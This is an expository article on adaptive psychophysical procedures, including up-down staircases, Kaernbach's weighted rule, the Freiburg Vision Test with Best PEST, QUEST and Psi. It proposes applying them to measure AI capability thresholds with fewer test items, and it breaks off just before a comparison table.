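# Adaptive staircase procedures from psychophysics as a way to measure AI capability thresholds

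## What is a threshold, and how does a staircase find it?

Psychophysics is the study of how physical stimuli such as light, sound and pressure relate to what people perceive. Gustav Theodor Fechner, a 19th-century German physicist and philosopher, coined the word and developed the first methods for measuring sensory thresholds (Treutwein, 1995, *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures*). A sensory threshold is, roughly, the faintest tone a person can hear or the smallest letter they can read.

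An adaptive staircase is a later way of finding a threshold. The experimenter makes the task harder after a success and easier after a failure, so most trials fall near the level where the person begins to fail. The procedure also works outside the study of perception. In 1948 Dixon and Mood published a statistical treatment of it for testing explosives. They dropped a weight onto specimens from different heights to estimate how much shock would set the explosive off. The method needs only a result that counts as success or failure and a way to make success less likely, and tests of AI systems can supply both.

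### A threshold is a probability

A listener who is played the same faint tone fifty times will hear it on some occasions and miss it on others. She will hear it more often as the volume rises, but no single volume separates the tones she can hear from those she can't. Grassi, Felline and colleagues (2024), in *PSYCHOACOUSTICS-WEB*, describe the threshold as an arbitrary point between floor and ceiling performance, such as the level that a person detects 50% of the time or the difference between two sounds that a person identifies correctly 70.7% of the time. A threshold should therefore be reported with its percentage.

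The curve behind these percentages is the psychometric function, which gives the probability of a correct response at each point of the difficulty scale. The difficulty scale is the single quantity that the experimenter varies to make trials harder or easier, and a trial is one presentation with one scored response. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2019), in *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions*, trace the name to Urban, who coined it in 1908 by analogy with the "biometric function", the probability of dying at each age. The usual formula is

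P(x) = g + (1 − g − l) F(x)

where x is a point on the difficulty scale and F is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 at the hard end to 1 at the easy end. F has two parameters of its own. One sets its position, and so the threshold. The other sets the slope, which is how fast success falls away as the task gets harder near the threshold. The remaining two parameters are the guess rate g, the probability of a correct response by chance when the subject cannot do the task, and the lapse rate l, the probability of failing a trial that is far below the subject's limit. Lapses come from blinks, wandering attention and fingers on the wrong key. Because of g and l, the curve runs from g up to 1 − l instead of from 0 to 1.

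In psychophysics, x usually measures the strength of the stimulus, so a larger x means an easier trial. If x instead measures difficulty, such as the number of instructions in a task, the curve slopes the other way, but the algebra is the same.

Treutwein gives a real curve of this kind. The subject saw nine stimuli at once, one of which was briefly interrupted, and had to say which one. Guessing should succeed one time in nine, or 11.1%. At the shortest interruption, over 35 sessions, the subject scored 9.4%. At interruptions far longer than the threshold, the subject still missed 2.4% of trials. The threshold in this design was the interruption length that gave 55.5% correct, halfway between one in nine and perfect. The halfway point would be 62.5% with four alternatives and 75% with two.

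### Fixed levels, or levels that follow the answers

One of Fechner's techniques, the method of constant stimuli, measures this curve directly. The experimenter picks several levels before the test, presents each many times in random order, and fits a curve to the share of correct responses at each level. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, gives the rule of thumb that the levels should run roughly from the 10% point to the 90% point, and adds that the experimenter often needs a preliminary experiment to find those points.

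Because this method collects data along the whole curve, the experimenter can check whether the assumed shape fits. But it is slow for someone who wants only the threshold, because a large share of the trials are at levels some distance from it. Rinderknecht, Lambercy and Gassert (2018), in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*, report that tests of the sense of joint position with this method typically last about 45 minutes, while a clinic can spare perhaps 15. Levitt also objects that the analysis pools all the data from a test, which hides any gradual change in the subject.

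A fixed AI benchmark battery is a set of test items that evaluators give in full to every model, regardless of how it answers, and usually score as a percentage correct. It resembles the method of constant stimuli because the items and their spread of difficulty are chosen before testing begins.

In an adaptive procedure, the level of each trial depends on the responses so far. Levitt argues that to place trials well, the experimenter has to know something about the quantity the trials are meant to measure. The experimenter learns more about it as the test goes on, so it makes sense to use that knowledge to place the remaining trials. Levitt also thinks a simple average of well-placed trials gives a better estimate than a sophisticated analysis of badly placed ones.

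Some adaptive procedures, including the one in the Freiburg Vision Test (FrACT), refit a curve after every answer. A staircase in the narrow sense raises or lowers the difficulty by fixed rules, without fitting a curve.

### Ten trials of a simple staircase

In a hearing test, for example, a listener reports whether she hears a tone. The experimenter starts at 18 decibels, lowers the level by 2 decibels after each "yes", and raises it by 2 after each "no". A run might go like this.

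| Trial | Level (dB) | Response | Next level (dB) | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | yes | 16 | |
| 2 | 16 | yes | 14 | |
| 3 | 14 | no | 16 | at 14 |
| 4 | 16 | yes | 14 | at 16 |
| 5 | 14 | yes | 12 | |
| 6 | 12 | no | 14 | at 12 |
| 7 | 14 | no | 16 | |
| 8 | 16 | yes | 14 | at 16 |
| 9 | 14 | no | 16 | at 14 |
| 10 | 16 | yes | 14 | at 16 |

A reversal is a trial at which the staircase changes direction. There are six here, and the simplest estimate of the threshold is their average: (14 + 16 + 12 + 16 + 14 + 16) / 6, or 14.7 decibels. Eight of the ten trials were at 14 or 16 decibels. The listener heard the tone on all four trials at 16 and on one of the four at 14, which is consistent with the estimate.

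Levitt cites sampling studies in which this average of peaks and valleys was more efficient than a maximum-likelihood fit (which picks the curve that makes the observed responses most probable) for experiments of fewer than 30 trials. He recommends using an even number of runs, where a run is a series of steps in one direction, because an extra peak or valley would bias the estimate.

### Where the rules settle

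Let p be the probability of a correct response at the current level and s the size of a step. Under the one-up one-down rule, the level goes down by s with probability p and up by s with probability 1 − p, so the average move is s(1 − p) − sp = s(1 − 2p). At easy levels, p is above 0.5 and the average move is downward, toward harder trials, while at hard levels it is upward. The average move is zero only where p = 0.5, so the trials cluster around that level and the staircase estimates the 50% threshold.

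That works for a listener who answers yes or no. It fails when she must choose between two alternatives, because she scores 50% by guessing. Once the tone is inaudible, the staircase is equally likely to move up or down at every level, so it has no tendency to return to levels she can hear.

Levitt's solution, the transformed up-down method, is to ask for more evidence before making the task harder. Under the two-down one-up rule the experimenter lowers the level only after two correct responses in a row and raises it after any error. Two correct responses have probability p². The ways to go up are an immediate error, with probability 1 − p, and a correct response followed by an error, with probability p(1 − p). Those add up to 1 − p². The staircase balances where the two directions are equally likely:

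p² = 1 − p², so p² = 0.5 and p = 0.707

A three-down one-up staircase balances where p³ = 0.5, so p is 79.4%, and a four-down one-up staircase balances at 84.1%. If the rule is reversed, so that the experimenter raises the level only after two errors in a row, the balance point is 29.3%.

None of these rules lands on 75%, the halfway point for a choice between two. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, gets there by making the steps unequal. The level moves after every trial, down by one amount after a correct response and up by another after an error. Balance requires that the average move be zero:

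(up step) × (1 − p) = (down step) × p, so (up step) / (down step) = p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.75 the ratio is 3. One decibel down after a correct response and three up after an error will settle at 75%, and other ratios will reach any other target. (The 1991 article prints this equation with the two step sizes swapped. Anyone who programs the rule should follow its wording, which is right.)

Kaernbach objects that the older rules ignore some responses. Under three-down one-up, two correct responses followed by an error move the level as far as an error on its own. In his simulations, with 10,000 runs for each condition, the weighted rule gave about 5% less error than two-down one-up, or the same precision in about 10% less time. He calls this gain "not extreme" and considers the rule's simplicity more important. The weighted rule also performed better with a badly chosen step size, which may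 matter more in practice than the 5%.

### Step size and stopping

With large steps, a staircase gets near the threshold quickly but then jumps back and forth across it. With small steps, it stays close once it arrives, but a short test may end before then. In Kaernbach's simulations, the best step was about one sixth of the spread of the psychometric function, which he defines as the distance between its 60% and 90% points. Smaller steps markedly harmed short runs, which never reached the threshold region and so stayed biased toward the starting level. Larger steps suited short runs but harmed long ones. An experimenter who doesn't know the spread should err on the large side. According to Levitt, making the first step of a run twice the best size reduces efficiency by 25%, while making it half the best size reduces efficiency by close to 100%.

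The obvious compromise is to start large and shrink. In 1951 Robbins and Monro gave a rule for doing so that provably converges on any target probability t:

next level = current level − (c / n)(z − t)

Here n is the trial number, c is a constant, and z is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an error. An error raises the level by ct/n, and a correct response lowers it by c(1 − t)/n. The ratio of the upward step to the downward step is t/(1 − t), the same as Kaernbach's, but here the steps shrink as the trials go on. The proof assumes only that the probability of a correct response rises steadily along the scale. Kesten's later, accelerated version shrinks the step only when the response switches between correct and incorrect, so a run that starts far from the threshold keeps taking large steps until it gets there.

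A staircase that is proven to converge eventually may still be inaccurate after twenty trials, so simulations of short runs are a better guide. *Small-sample characterization of stochastic approximation staircases in forced-choice adaptive threshold estimation* (2007) reports that the accelerated version was accurate regardless of the curve's spread and outperformed classical staircases with a fixed step. Both results required a clearly easy first trial and a large first step.

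Laboratory practice is looser. Levitt advises continuing for at least six or eight reversals. Grassi and colleagues describe 12 or 16 as typical, with the first four run at a large step and left out of the average. Kaernbach (2009), *Re: Usual settings for the transformed up-down procedure*, is a message to a mailing list for hearing researchers in which he describes his own practice. He halves the step after the second reversal and again after the fourth. He then keeps it fixed, because simulations assume a constant psychometric function and a real one fluctuates. He also averages all the levels after the fourth reversal, including the one that would have come next. For the ten trials above, those levels are 14, 16 and 14, which happen to average 14.7 again.

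### How much one trial can teach

The reason for crowding trials around the threshold has an exact form. Fisher information measures how much one trial is expected to narrow the estimate of the threshold. For a trial at level x it is

I(x) = P′(x)² / [P(x)(1 − P(x))]

where P′(x) is the steepness of the psychometric function at x. The top of the fraction is large where a small shift in the threshold would noticeably change the chance of success. The bottom is the variance of a single right-or-wrong response, that is, the noise. Information adds up over independent trials, and one divided by the total is about the smallest variance that a good estimate of the threshold can have. Treutwein's yardstick for an ideal procedure is exactly this quantity for n trials that all fall at the threshold.

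The numbers below are for a logistic curve, F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), with the threshold at zero and no lapses. Trials at negative distances from the threshold are harder.

| Distance from threshold | Success, yes/no task | Information | Success, choice of two | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 1% | 0.0099 | 50.5% | 0.0001 |
| −2.2 | 10% | 0.09 | 55% | 0.008 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 75% | 0.083 |
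| +2.2 | 90% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.043 |
| +4.6 | 99% | 0.0099 | 99.5% | 0.005 |

In the yes/no task, one trial at the threshold gives about as much information about where the threshold is as 25 trials at a level where the subject succeeds 99% of the time. Success at the 99% level is nearly certain, so it shows that the threshold lies somewhere below that level but not how far below. Twenty trials at the threshold give a standard error of 0.45 units on this scale, and twenty at the 99% level give 2.25.

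Guessing reduces the information in each trial, especially in hard trials. With two alternatives, a trial at the threshold carries a third of the information it carries in the yes/no task, and a trial far beyond the subject's ability carries almost none, because a lucky guess looks the same as real success. Guessing also moves the most informative level, which for this curve is at 81% correct. Three-down one-up, at 79.4%, is close to that level, while two-down one-up, at 70.7%, gives about a fifth less information per trial. This fits the advice of Grassi and colleagues to use three-down one-up with two alternatives and two-down one-up with three. Lapses mainly reduce the information in easy trials. With a lapse rate of 2%, a yes/no trial at the +4.6 level keeps only a third of the little information it had, since a miss there may be only a slip.

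Placing trials where they best measure the threshold gives a poor estimate of the slope. Levitt works this out for a curve in the shape of a cumulative normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Trials at the midpoint are best for estimating the threshold, and trials 1.57σ to either side are best for estimating the slope. Placing them one σ to either side gives roughly 70% of the best attainable precision for both. A simple staircase concentrates its trials around the midpoint, so it finds where a subject starts to fail but gives little information about how suddenly performance drops.

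### Saying yes, or picking one

The listener in the ten-trial example reported her own experience, so nobody could mark a "yes" as wrong. Two people with equally good hearing can differ in how sure they want to be before they say yes. The more cautious one says no to more faint tones, so the staircase goes up and she ends with a higher threshold.

Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026), in *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, tested 74 people for this effect and analysed the results of 69. The task was to spot faint grey circles in a checkerboard that appeared for 50 milliseconds. Each person completed four threshold procedures of 200 trials, all aimed at 70% accuracy, and then did 100 new trials at each of the four resulting contrasts. Half of those new trials had no circles. At the contrast set by an ordinary two-down one-up staircase, in which every trial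 contained circles, people scored 84% on the new trials. They scored 71% at the contrast set by a modified staircase, which used blocks of ten trials, five with circles and five without, and adjusted the contrast according to accuracy over both kinds. The average threshold was a contrast of 44 with the ordinary staircase and 33 with the modified one.

Some of this gap comes from how accuracy was scored. The ordinary staircase targets about 71% of circles detected, but the fresh trials also gave credit for correctly saying no to an empty board. A person who detects 71% of the circles and wrongly reports them on 8% of the empty boards scores 81% on the fresh trials, so even an ordinary staircase that worked perfectly would have overshot 70%. Simulated observers with the same underlying accuracy but different levels of caution provide firmer evidence. For the cautious ones, the classical procedures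 put the threshold 3.5 to 7.1 contrast points too high, while the modified staircase was off by 0.16. The real participants were also cautious, with false alarms on only 8 to 12% of empty boards.

Adding empty trials was not enough by itself. When Tarasi and colleagues added them to the method of constant stimuli, people still scored 84% on the fresh trials, because the curve fit treated the empty trials as one more contrast level and could not use them to correct the others.

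Another way to deal with the problem is forced choice, in which the listener hears two intervals, only one of which contains the tone, and must say which. Every answer is right or wrong, so a general reluctance to say yes can't affect the result. The drawback is the guess rate, which causes the loss of information shown in the right-hand half of the table above. Forced choice also doesn't measure the senses alone, because people may favour one interval when unsure. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana argue that psychometric functions from different methods disagree even for the same person, because each mixes what the person sensed with how they decided and how they were allowed to answer. Changing the answer format can therefore shift a threshold even when the underlying ability stays the same.

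### What the method takes for granted

A staircase needs a single difficulty scale to move along. Treutwein limits his review to tasks that have one, which excludes, for example, judgements about the similarity of words, since these have no natural order from easy to hard. Loudness and letter size meet the requirement easily because the experimenter controls them physically, and any two 14-decibel tones of the same pitch are interchangeable. When items differ in content, someone has to show that two items with the same stated difficulty are equally hard.

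The probability of success must also be monotone, meaning that it never falls as trials move toward the easy end of the scale. Levitt lists four assumptions behind the usual procedures and regards this as the only one that an up-down staircase needs. This assumption can fail in ordinary perception. People judge depth from the small difference between the images in their two eyes, and they lose the impression of depth when the difference is too small or too large. If a staircase goes past the difference at which depth is easiest to see, an error leads the experimenter to increase the difference, which makes the next trial harder.

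Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated such observers with 60 to 120 trials. They left out up-down staircases and compared the method of constant stimuli with five adaptive methods that keep a running estimate of the curve. For observers with monotone curves, the adaptive methods had a median bias below 1%. For observers whose performance peaked and then fell, every method that assumed a monotone curve had a median bias above 4,000%, and doubling the number of trials barely helped. The error came from assuming the wrong shape, and the bias fell below 5% once the researchers allowed for a peak.

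Trials should be independent, meaning that the chance of success at a given level does not depend on earlier trials. A simple staircase can violate this, because an alert subject can work out that a miss will bring an easier trial. Levitt recommends running two staircases at once and switching between them at random. To test for dependence, he suggests using one staircase for trials that follow a positive response and the other for trials that follow a negative one. If earlier answers have no influence, their thresholds should agree. In data from one listener detecting a tone, the two thresholds were about 1 decibel apart.

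Last, the subject's psychometric function should stay the same throughout the measurement. People tire, lose concentration and improve with practice. Up-down staircases tolerate such drift better than fixed levels do, because the trials follow the threshold as it moves, and Levitt counts tracking gradual change among their most useful applications. But averaging the reversals into a single threshold hides the drift. If a listener's threshold rises gradually from 12 to 16 decibels during a run, the reversals will average about 14, which was the listener's threshold only around the middle of the run.

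## How does FrACT measure eyesight in 18 trials?

The Freiburg Vision Test (FrACT) is a free computer program that measures how fine a detail a person can see. According to its home page, Michael Bach of the University of Freiburg wrote the first version in 1985, and vision laboratories, optometrists and clinical trials worldwide now use it. In Bach (2007), *The Freiburg Visual Acuity Test – Variability unchanged by post-hoc re-analysis*, an 18-trial run took 1.7 minutes on average.

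Unlike an up-down staircase, FrACT fits a psychometric function to all the answers so far and uses that curve to set the difficulty of the next trial.

### One run

The usual target is the Landolt C, a ring with a gap in one of eight directions. The person answers by pressing one of eight buttons. *The Freiburg Visual Acuity Test* (Bach, 1996) describes a box with the buttons arranged to match the positions of the gap. The person has to press one even if she sees no gap. This forced choice makes the guess rate one in eight, or 12.5%.

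The difficulty of a trial depends on the size of the ring. Eye specialists measure this size in LogMAR, the base-10 logarithm of the gap's width in minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree). A person who can just make out a gap of one minute has an acuity of 0 LogMAR, or 20/20 vision. Someone who needs a gap of ten minutes has an acuity of 1.0, so lower numbers mean better sight. A step of 0.1 is one line on a standard eye chart, and halving the ring subtracts about 0.3.

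A run starts with a large ring, at 1.0 LogMAR. Each correct answer halves its size, to 0.7, 0.4 and then 0.1, until the first error. Bach (2024) explains in *Freiburg vision test (FrACT)* that this opening avoids too large a drop in size between the first and second rings. A curve fitted to a single correct answer would put the threshold at the smallest size on the scale. In the current version, described in *Manual of the Freiburg Vision Test ‘FrACT₁₀’* (Bach, 2026), the fitted curve sets the ring size after four trials, even if all four answers were correct.

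The starting size matters for people with very poor sight. Someone who can't see the first ring still has a one-in-eight chance of guessing where its gap is, and a correct guess makes the next ring even smaller. The manual suggests starting these people at 2.5 LogMAR.

### The Best PEST rule

After the opening, FrACT follows a rule called Best PEST, which Lieberman and Pentland published in 1982. PEST stands for "parameter estimation by sequential testing". Best PEST assumes a psychometric function with a known guess rate and a fixed slope, so only the threshold is unknown. After each answer, the program calculates how probable all the answers so far would be for every possible threshold. It shows the next ring at the threshold that makes those answers most probable. The threshold estimate after the last trial is the result.

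FrACT defines the threshold as the size at which a person gets 56.25% right, halfway between 12.5% and 100%. *Determining visual acuity using European normal values* (1998) explains that the curve is steepest there, so chance fluctuations disturb the result least. For a logistic curve with eight choices, a trial gives the most Fisher information at about 60% correct, but a trial at the midpoint gives only 1% less.

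Conventional chart testing gives slightly different results from FrACT. It usually requires three correct out of five, or 60%, and works from large letters down to small ones. By default, FrACT adds 0.05 LogMAR to its estimate to make the two results comparable.

### Three updates on a small grid

Suppose the threshold t can take only six values, from 0.0 to 0.5 LogMAR, and the probability of a correct answer to a ring of size x is

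P = 1/8 + (7/8) / (1 + e^(−10(x − t)))

The slope of 10 is illustrative. With that slope, a person would answer correctly 56.25% of the time for a ring at the threshold size, 76.5% for one 0.1 LogMAR larger, and 36.0% for one 0.1 LogMAR smaller.

A person reads the rings at 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4 correctly and gets the one at 0.1 wrong. The first row of the table gives the probability of those four results for each candidate threshold. Each later row multiplies the row above by the probability of one more answer.

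| Answers so far | t = 0.0 | t = 0.1 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.3 | t = 0.4 | t = 0.5 | Next ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening four | 0.231 | 0.418 | 0.569 | **0.580** | 0.448 | 0.276 | 0.3 |
| + correct at 0.3 | 0.222 | 0.375 | **0.435** | 0.326 | 0.162 | 0.063 | 0.2 |
| + correct at 0.2 | 0.199 | **0.287** | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.037 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| + wrong at 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.125 | **0.157** | 0.091 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.2 |

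After the opening, a threshold of 0.3 has a slightly higher likelihood than 0.2 (0.580 against 0.569), so the next ring has size 0.3. The person reads it correctly. The probability of that answer would be 0.5625 if her threshold were 0.3 and 0.765 if it were 0.2. Multiplying each likelihood by the matching probability gives 0.326 for 0.3 and 0.435 for 0.2, so the best estimate moves to 0.2. A correct answer at size 0.2 moves it to 0.1, and an error at size 0.1 moves it back to 0.2.

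The steps are all equal here only because the grid is so coarse. On a fine grid they shrink as the answers accumulate. Once the trials cluster around the threshold, an error on the nth informative trial makes the next ring larger by about P/(nP′), and a correct answer makes it smaller by about (1 − P)/(nP′), where P is 0.5625 and P′ is the steepness of the curve at the threshold. These are the shrinking steps of Robbins and Monro, with the constant c set to 1/P′. With the slope of the example, an error on the fifteenth informative trial enlarges the ring by about 4%, and a correct answer shrinks it by about 3%.

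### How well two runs agree

The true acuity of a person's eye is unknown, so researchers usually judge an eye test by repeating it. The limits of agreement are the range that holds 95% of the differences between two measurements of the same person. For the 2024 study, Bach tested 26 people in 78 pairs of runs. Each run had 48 trials, and he recorded the program's estimate after every sixth trial. In some runs, people looked through a translucent foil that blurred the rings. The largest threshold size was about 60 times the smallest.

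| Trials | Limits of agreement (LogMAR) | Factor in size | Square-root model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | ±0.46 | 2.9 | ±0.46 (set to match) |
| 18 | ±0.17 | 1.5 | ±0.21 |
| 48 | ±0.12 | 1.3 | ±0.12 |

If one 18-trial run measures a person's threshold as a gap of 1 minute of arc, a second run will usually give a value between 0.68 and 1.48 minutes. Both runs contribute error to that difference, so if their errors are independent, a single run is off by less, within about ±0.12 LogMAR in 95% of cases. The spread between runs, in LogMAR, did not depend noticeably on how good the person's sight was.

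Close agreement between two runs doesn't prove that a test is accurate, because both can share the same bias. An early comparison with the German standard test offers some reassurance. *The Freiburg Vision Test* (1993) reports measurements on 23 patients, most with cataracts, using rings with four gap positions. FrACT's results did not differ significantly from the standard test's, and FrACT was about twice as fast.

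The last column of the table comes from a simple model. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, but that rule alone fitted Bach's data poorly. He then took into account that the first three rings are so large that nearly everyone reads them. Those trials give little information about the threshold, so he subtracted them:

limits of agreement = constant / √(n − 3)

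The model fits well at both ends but not at 18 trials, where the measured limits are narrower than it predicts. Precision improves quickly up to 18 trials, then more slowly than the model implies. Bach calls this bend in the curve a "kink" and has no explanation for it, though he found a similar bend in his 1996 data. It may occur because a person's sight or attention varies a little from run to run. More trials within a run would not average out this variation, so the gains would level off.

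Other data are mixed. The Freiburg Vision Test home page lists an unpublished study of 90 people in which the limits narrowed only from ±0.171 at 18 trials to ±0.141 at 36, while the model predicts about ±0.115. But in a 2016 study of 86 people, the limits narrowed from ±0.22 at 18 trials to ±0.19 at 24, as the model predicts. Across the studies on the page, the limits at 18 trials range from ±0.15 to ±0.22.

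The kink matters because Bach's case for 18 trials as the optimum rests on it. In the square-root model every trial after the third adds the same amount of information, so no run length stands out. In the measured data one does. If one divided by the squared limits counts as the information in a run, then the 18-trial runs gathered 2.4 times as much per trial as the 6-trial runs and 1.3 times as much as the 48-trial runs. (The article describes the optimum as a maximum of the limits multiplied by testing time. By its own figures that product is larger at 48 trials than at 18.)

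For more precision, Bach suggests averaging two runs of moderate length, since a second run also shows how well the results repeat.

### Fewer choices, more trials

The default is 18 trials for eight choices, 24 for four and 32 for two, since guessing makes each trial less informative. For a logistic curve with slope s and guess rate g, a trial at the midpoint carries Fisher information of

I = s²(1 − g) / (4(1 + g))

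| Choices | Guess rate | Threshold | Information per trial | Default trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | 56.25% | 0.19 s² | 18 | 3.5 s² |
| 4 | 25% | 62.5% | 0.15 s² | 24 | 3.6 s² |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 0.08 s² | 32 | 2.7 s² |

The first two defaults give almost the same total. Bach adopted them in 2013 based on a study, not this formula, so the formula serves as a check on them. The two-choice test, which FrACT uses to measure how well people can judge whether two lines are aligned, would need 42 trials to match that total. The manual calls 32 trials "the lowest limit; more is better". A task in which nobody could succeed by guessing would give 0.25 s² per trial and reach 3.5 s² in 14 trials.

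The formula roughly matches Bach's measurements. With a slope of 10, as in the worked example, 15 trials at the threshold should give limits of agreement of ±0.16. Bach measured ±0.17 after 18 trials, about 15 of which were informative.

Even with eight choices, a few people guess correctly so often that their result is better than any human eye could achieve. By default, FrACT caps the displayed acuity at −0.3 LogMAR, twice that of 20/20 vision, but keeps the original value in the exported data.

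### Why the run has a fixed length

A program could also run trials until its estimate was precise enough. Bach tried this in pilot studies and found two problems.

First, the program has to estimate its own precision from the same few answers. Early in a run, the answers sometimes agree closely by chance, which makes the measurement look much more precise than it is. A program that checks its precision after every trial will stop the first time this happens.

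The second problem is that measuring the spread requires trials well away from the threshold, for example to find how steep the person's curve is. Those trials take time and add little to the threshold estimate. The program could avoid them by assuming a slope, but then the calculated precision would depend almost entirely on the number of trials, so most runs would stop after about the same number.

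FrACT can report its uncertainty after a run has ended, which avoids the problem of stopping on a lucky streak. It uses bootstrapping, which means re-estimating the threshold from many random resamples of the data. A sample record in the manual, from a run of only 12 trials with letters, gives an acuity of 0.024 LogMAR with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.445.

### Easy trials

People get nearly half of the rings near their threshold wrong, which can be discouraging. From trial 12 onward, FrACT makes every sixth ring easier, which the Freiburg Vision Test's *FAQ* says is meant to reassure people. The default run lengths of 18 and 24 are multiples of six so that the run ends with an easy ring, although the default of 32 is not a multiple of six.

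FrACT's easy trials used to be three times the estimated threshold size and are now 1.6 times. With the slope from the worked example, a person whose threshold matches the estimate would answer correctly 99% of the time at the old size and 90% at the new one. An easy trial now provides about 45% as much information as a trial at threshold, up from about 4%.

### What if the slope is wrong?

FrACT assumes the same slope for everyone, although people differ. In the 2007 study, Bach refitted the data from 18-trial runs, estimating both the threshold and the slope. The slopes varied widely, but the thresholds stayed within 1% of the original results. Fitting the slope also did not make repeat runs agree more closely.

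This is partly because all curves with the same threshold pass through the same point, 56.25%, whatever their slope. If most trials are close to that point, a wrong slope barely changes the predicted answers. The result may not hold for every test, though. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, a study of depth perception, warns that a wrong fixed slope can bias the threshold.

A person's true slope still affects how precise the result can be. Bach's *Simulator* provides an artificial observer that answers FrACT's trials according to a chosen threshold, slope and lapse rate. Because the true threshold is known, simulations can reveal a bias that repeat testing would miss. Simulated results are also further from the true threshold when the slope is shallow. In theory, halving the slope doubles the standard error, so the test would need four times as many informative trials for the same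 precision.

### QUEST: starting from what is already known

Best PEST starts without assuming that any threshold is more likely than another. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible threshold before the first trial. An experimenter might base it on earlier patients. After each answer, the program multiplies the probability of each threshold by the probability of that answer if that threshold were correct, as in the table above, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

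Suppose most people at a clinic see well, and the prior for the six thresholds from 0.0 to 0.5 is 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4%. After the first four answers of the worked example, the posterior is 24%, 28%, 23%, 15%, 7% and 3%. The most probable threshold is now 0.1, whereas Best PEST chose 0.3. With so few answers, the prior still has a large effect on the estimate.

That can save trials if the prior suits the person, but a poorly suited prior pulls the estimate toward the wrong value until enough answers have accumulated. According to Psychtoolbox, a vision research software package that includes QUEST, the original version placed each trial at the mode, or peak, of the posterior, but dealt with this problem by dividing the prior out before calculating the final result. In the example, that would bring the estimate back to 0.3. With a flat prior, which gives every threshold the same probability,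 QUEST chooses the same trials as Best PEST.

According to Psychtoolbox's *Quest* documentation, later researchers recommended using the mean of the posterior rather than its mode. In the example, the mean is 0.16. It reflects the whole distribution, including the sizeable chance that the threshold is 0.2 or higher.

### Psi: learning the slope as well

The Psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler published in 1999, estimates the threshold and the slope together, so each candidate is now a pair, such as a threshold of 0.2 with a slope of 5. Estimating the slope requires some trials away from the threshold. For example, two candidates with a threshold of 0.2 and slopes of 5 and 20 both predict 56.25% correct for a ring at 0.2, so the answer to that ring can't help to decide between them. A ring at 0.35 does help, because they predict 72% and 96% correct.

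Barthelmé and Mamassian (2008), in *A flexible Bayesian method for adaptive measurement in psychophysics*, set out how Psi chooses a trial. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when many candidates are about equally probable and low when one stands out. For each size that it could show next, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the probability of a correct answer, averaged over all the candidates according to their current probabilities.
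2. It works out what the posterior would be after a correct answer and after an error, and the entropy of each.
3. It averages the two entropies, weighted by the probability of each answer.

It then shows the size with the lowest average entropy. If the two candidates above are equally probable, the entropy is 1 bit. A ring at 0.2 would leave the entropy at 1 bit, and a ring at 0.35 would reduce it to 0.92 on average. Psi looks only one trial ahead, because planning the whole remaining run would take too much computation.

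Eighteen trials are too few to estimate the slope accurately, which is a strong argument for keeping the slope fixed in FrACT. *Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain* presents a similar method that needed about 30 trials for a good estimate of the threshold and about 500 for an equally accurate estimate of the slope.

A later version, psi-marginal, is a compromise that lets the experimenter treat the slope or the lapse rate as a nuisance parameter. According to the Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method* page, the program then collects information about that parameter only as far as this improves the estimate of what the experimenter wants to know. In the simulations by Chopin and colleagues, psi-marginal estimated the threshold about as precisely in 60 trials as Psi did in 120.

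### QUEST+ and the price of flexibility

Watson's *QUEST+* (2017) extended the approach to estimate the lapse rate along with the threshold and slope, and to vary several properties of the stimulus at once. An experimenter could use it to measure how the faintest visible contrast depends on the fineness of a pattern, whereas QUEST would need a separate run for each pattern. However, the computation grows quickly. With 50 possible thresholds, 20 slopes and 5 lapse rates, the program has to track 5,000 combinations.

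All these methods also assume a particular shape for the psychometric function. Audiffren and Bresciani (2022), in *Model Based or Model Free?*, compared Psi and QUEST+ with three methods that assume much less, one of them an ordinary staircase. In their simulations, Psi and QUEST+ did well when the observer's curve had a standard shape. When the shape was unusual, the methods with weaker assumptions soon overtook them.

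Allowing for more curve shapes can also lead a method to report a threshold that doesn't exist. Chopin and colleagues also simulated observers who answered at random and so had no threshold. When the methods assumed a curve that only rises, they almost never reported a measurable threshold for these observers. When the methods allowed the curve to rise and then fall, one variant of Psi reported a measurable threshold in 33% of 60-trial runs and 21% of 120-trial runs, compared with about 4% and 0.15% for psi-marginal.

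## How many test items does adaptive selection save?

Like FrACT, an adaptive test of an AI model would skip most of the items that the model will almost certainly pass or fail. How many items this saves compared with a fixed battery depends mainly on how widely the items vary in difficulty and how quickly the model's success rate falls near the threshold.

### The saving in theory

Suppose the probability of success falls along the difficulty scale x in a logistic curve with threshold t and slope b:

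P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(b(x − t)))

The Fisher information of one item is then b²P(1 − P). The steepness of the curve is bP(1 − P), so the information is b times the steepness. As x runs from very easy to very hard, P falls from 1 to 0, which means that the steepness adds up to 1 over the whole scale and the information adds up to b. A fixed battery of n items spread evenly over a range of width R has n/R items per unit of difficulty, so its total information is

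fixed battery: nb/R

An ideal adaptive test puts all n items at the threshold, where P is 0.5:

adaptive test: nb²/4

Dividing the second by the first gives bR/4, so an adaptive test needs about bR/4 times fewer items for the same precision.

The table compares a steep curve with a shallow one for a set of tasks that spans 16 doublings of difficulty, such as tasks that take people from one second to about 18 hours. The steep curve has a slope of 2 per doubling, so a model has an 88% chance of success on a task one doubling easier than its threshold. The shallow curve has a slope of 0.5, which lowers that chance to 62%.

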